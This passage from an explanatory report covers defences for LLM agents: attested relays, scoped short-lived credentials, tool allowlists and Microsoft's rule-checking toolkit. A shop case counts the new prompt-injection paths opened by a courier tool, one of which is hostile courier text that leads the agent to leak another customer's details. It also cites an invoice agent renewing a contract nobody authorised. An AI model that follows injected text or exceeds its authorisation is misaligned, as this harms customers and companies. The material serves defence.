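A relay can use this kind of hardware without the model provider's help. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a relay that handles customers' text only inside an isolated program, which the customer's software verifies first. The relay blocked all four kinds of tampering they tried and added about 6 milliseconds per request. The program passes each request unchanged to an approved provider, so the relay's owner could not swap the model name inside it. The design assumes that the provider is honest, so it does not protect against a model switch after the request leaves the relay.

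| Check | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging the model name | Nobody's, if responses include a name | What the endpoint reports | Almost none |
| Repeated comparison | Nobody's, but it needs a trusted reference | That answers differ from the reference | 135 requests per model to each side in Wu and colleagues' design |
| Signed response | The model provider's | That nobody altered the signed parts on the way | About 3 milliseconds |
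| Attested relay | The relay's | That the relay passed on the request and response unchanged | About 6 milliseconds |
| Attested model server | The model host's | Which software ran, and which weights if the checksum covers them | 1–3% of output if well configured, otherwise up to 40% |

### Limits on credentials, tools and calls

The shop also needs protection during the hours or weeks before a review finds a change. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving an agent a separate token for each task. The agent's program exchanges this token for short-lived ones, each limited to a particular system and action. Access should end when the task does. At the shop, opening a ticket could create a token that lets the agent read one customer's record and expires when the ticket closes. This would counter credential drift, since access would disappear unless somebody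 renewed it.

Short token lifetimes help most against theft. A token stolen at a random moment remains valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute one. Short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the harmful call while the token is valid. The possible damage then depends on how much the token lets the agent access. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, because a token may outlive the task and work already under way may continue after the token is revoked.

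OpenAI recommends keeping a list of approved tool capabilities, with the expected effect of each and the agents allowed to use it. An update may let a read-only connector change data, so the new action should stay blocked until its owner has reviewed it. In the courier's case, which is almost the same, the shop should keep the new tool's description out of the model's input as well as blocking calls to it, because a description can change how an agent uses its other tools. A fixed list causes delays, and OpenAI notes that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards less supervised alternatives.

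Microsoft has released the Agent Governance Toolkit, which sits between an agent and its tool servers and checks each call against written rules. The rules cover the tool, the arguments and the agent's identity, and the toolkit can allow the call, deny it or ask for approval. The same call gets the same decision each time, however persuasive the text that led to it. In Microsoft's own small benchmarks, applying the rules took less than a millisecond per call.

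Microsoft also tested an agent with safety rules only in its instructions. Of 45 hostile scenarios, 12 (about 27%) led to a violation. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 41%. This is evidence against relying on instructions alone, but it doesn't show how much the toolkit helps, because the announcement gives no violation rate with the toolkit switched on. OpenAI's guide offers no measurements for its recommendations either. The case for both the toolkit and the recommendations rests mainly on how access control works, because a database that blocks a lookup will block it regardless of the model's input.

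These limits reduce the harm from an injection but don't prevent the injection itself, because they act after the model has produced a call. An attacker can use only the calls that the agent's credentials, tool list and rules allow. The shop can allow fewer calls, but if it removes any that the task needs, the agent stops working properly. Even perfect limits therefore leave the attacker any calls that serve the attack and are also needed for the task. For example, a rule can forbid looking up a stranger's address because the task doesn't need it. The task does require emailing the ticket's author, however, and an injection could still put false information in that email.

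Rules about single calls can also miss harm that comes from a sequence. Microsoft says its toolkit does not yet connect calls that are acceptable separately but harmful together, such as reading a private record and then sending an email. OpenAI gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

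The limits apply whatever caused a bad call. A program that checks each call against its own list of permitted tools would reject the prohibited calls that some relays returned in Wu and colleagues' tests, without needing to identify their source. OpenAI advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. A cap on refunds therefore belongs in the shop's payment system, where it applies whichever route the agent takes.

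### Reviewing the courier's tool and the wider account

Suppose the shop's agent still has its original four tools, which allow 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 combinations of a private source, a source of outside text and a way to send data out. The nightly comparison now reports a new tool and a wider credential. The returns export is a third private source. The courier's tool counts twice, because it brings in text from outside and sends delivery instructions out. The new total is

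3 × 2 × 2 = 12

which is ten more than before. Someone who reviewed only the tool would find six new combinations, and someone who reviewed only the account would find one. The other three exist only when both changes are in place. In one of them, hostile text from the courier leads the agent to copy another customer's details from the export into delivery instructions.

| Test to repeat | Reason |
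|---|---|
| Hostile text in tickets and in the courier's results | The agent can now redirect goods, and the courier's text is a new way in |
| Ordinary tickets, on the usual model and the permitted fallback | The new description may change which tool each model chooses |
| Lookups in the returns export | The rule that limits lookups to the ticket's author may cover only the main database |
| The ten new combinations | Nobody has tested them |

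At the hypothetical price of 10 cents a run used earlier, running 300 ordinary tickets on each of the two models would cost $60. The shop doesn't need to repeat tests of code that neither change affects, such as the code that reads the format of a tool call. Until the other tests pass, the courier's tool stays off the approved list and the account keeps its old permissions.

The review may also lead the shop to approve narrower permissions than people requested. The shop could let the account read only the export rows that belong to the ticket's author, and let the agent redirect a parcel only to an address already on the customer's record. The address rule would stop an injected request from sending a parcel to a stranger, even if the model followed it. It would also block a customer who moved last week and hasn't updated their record, so support staff would have to handle that ticket.
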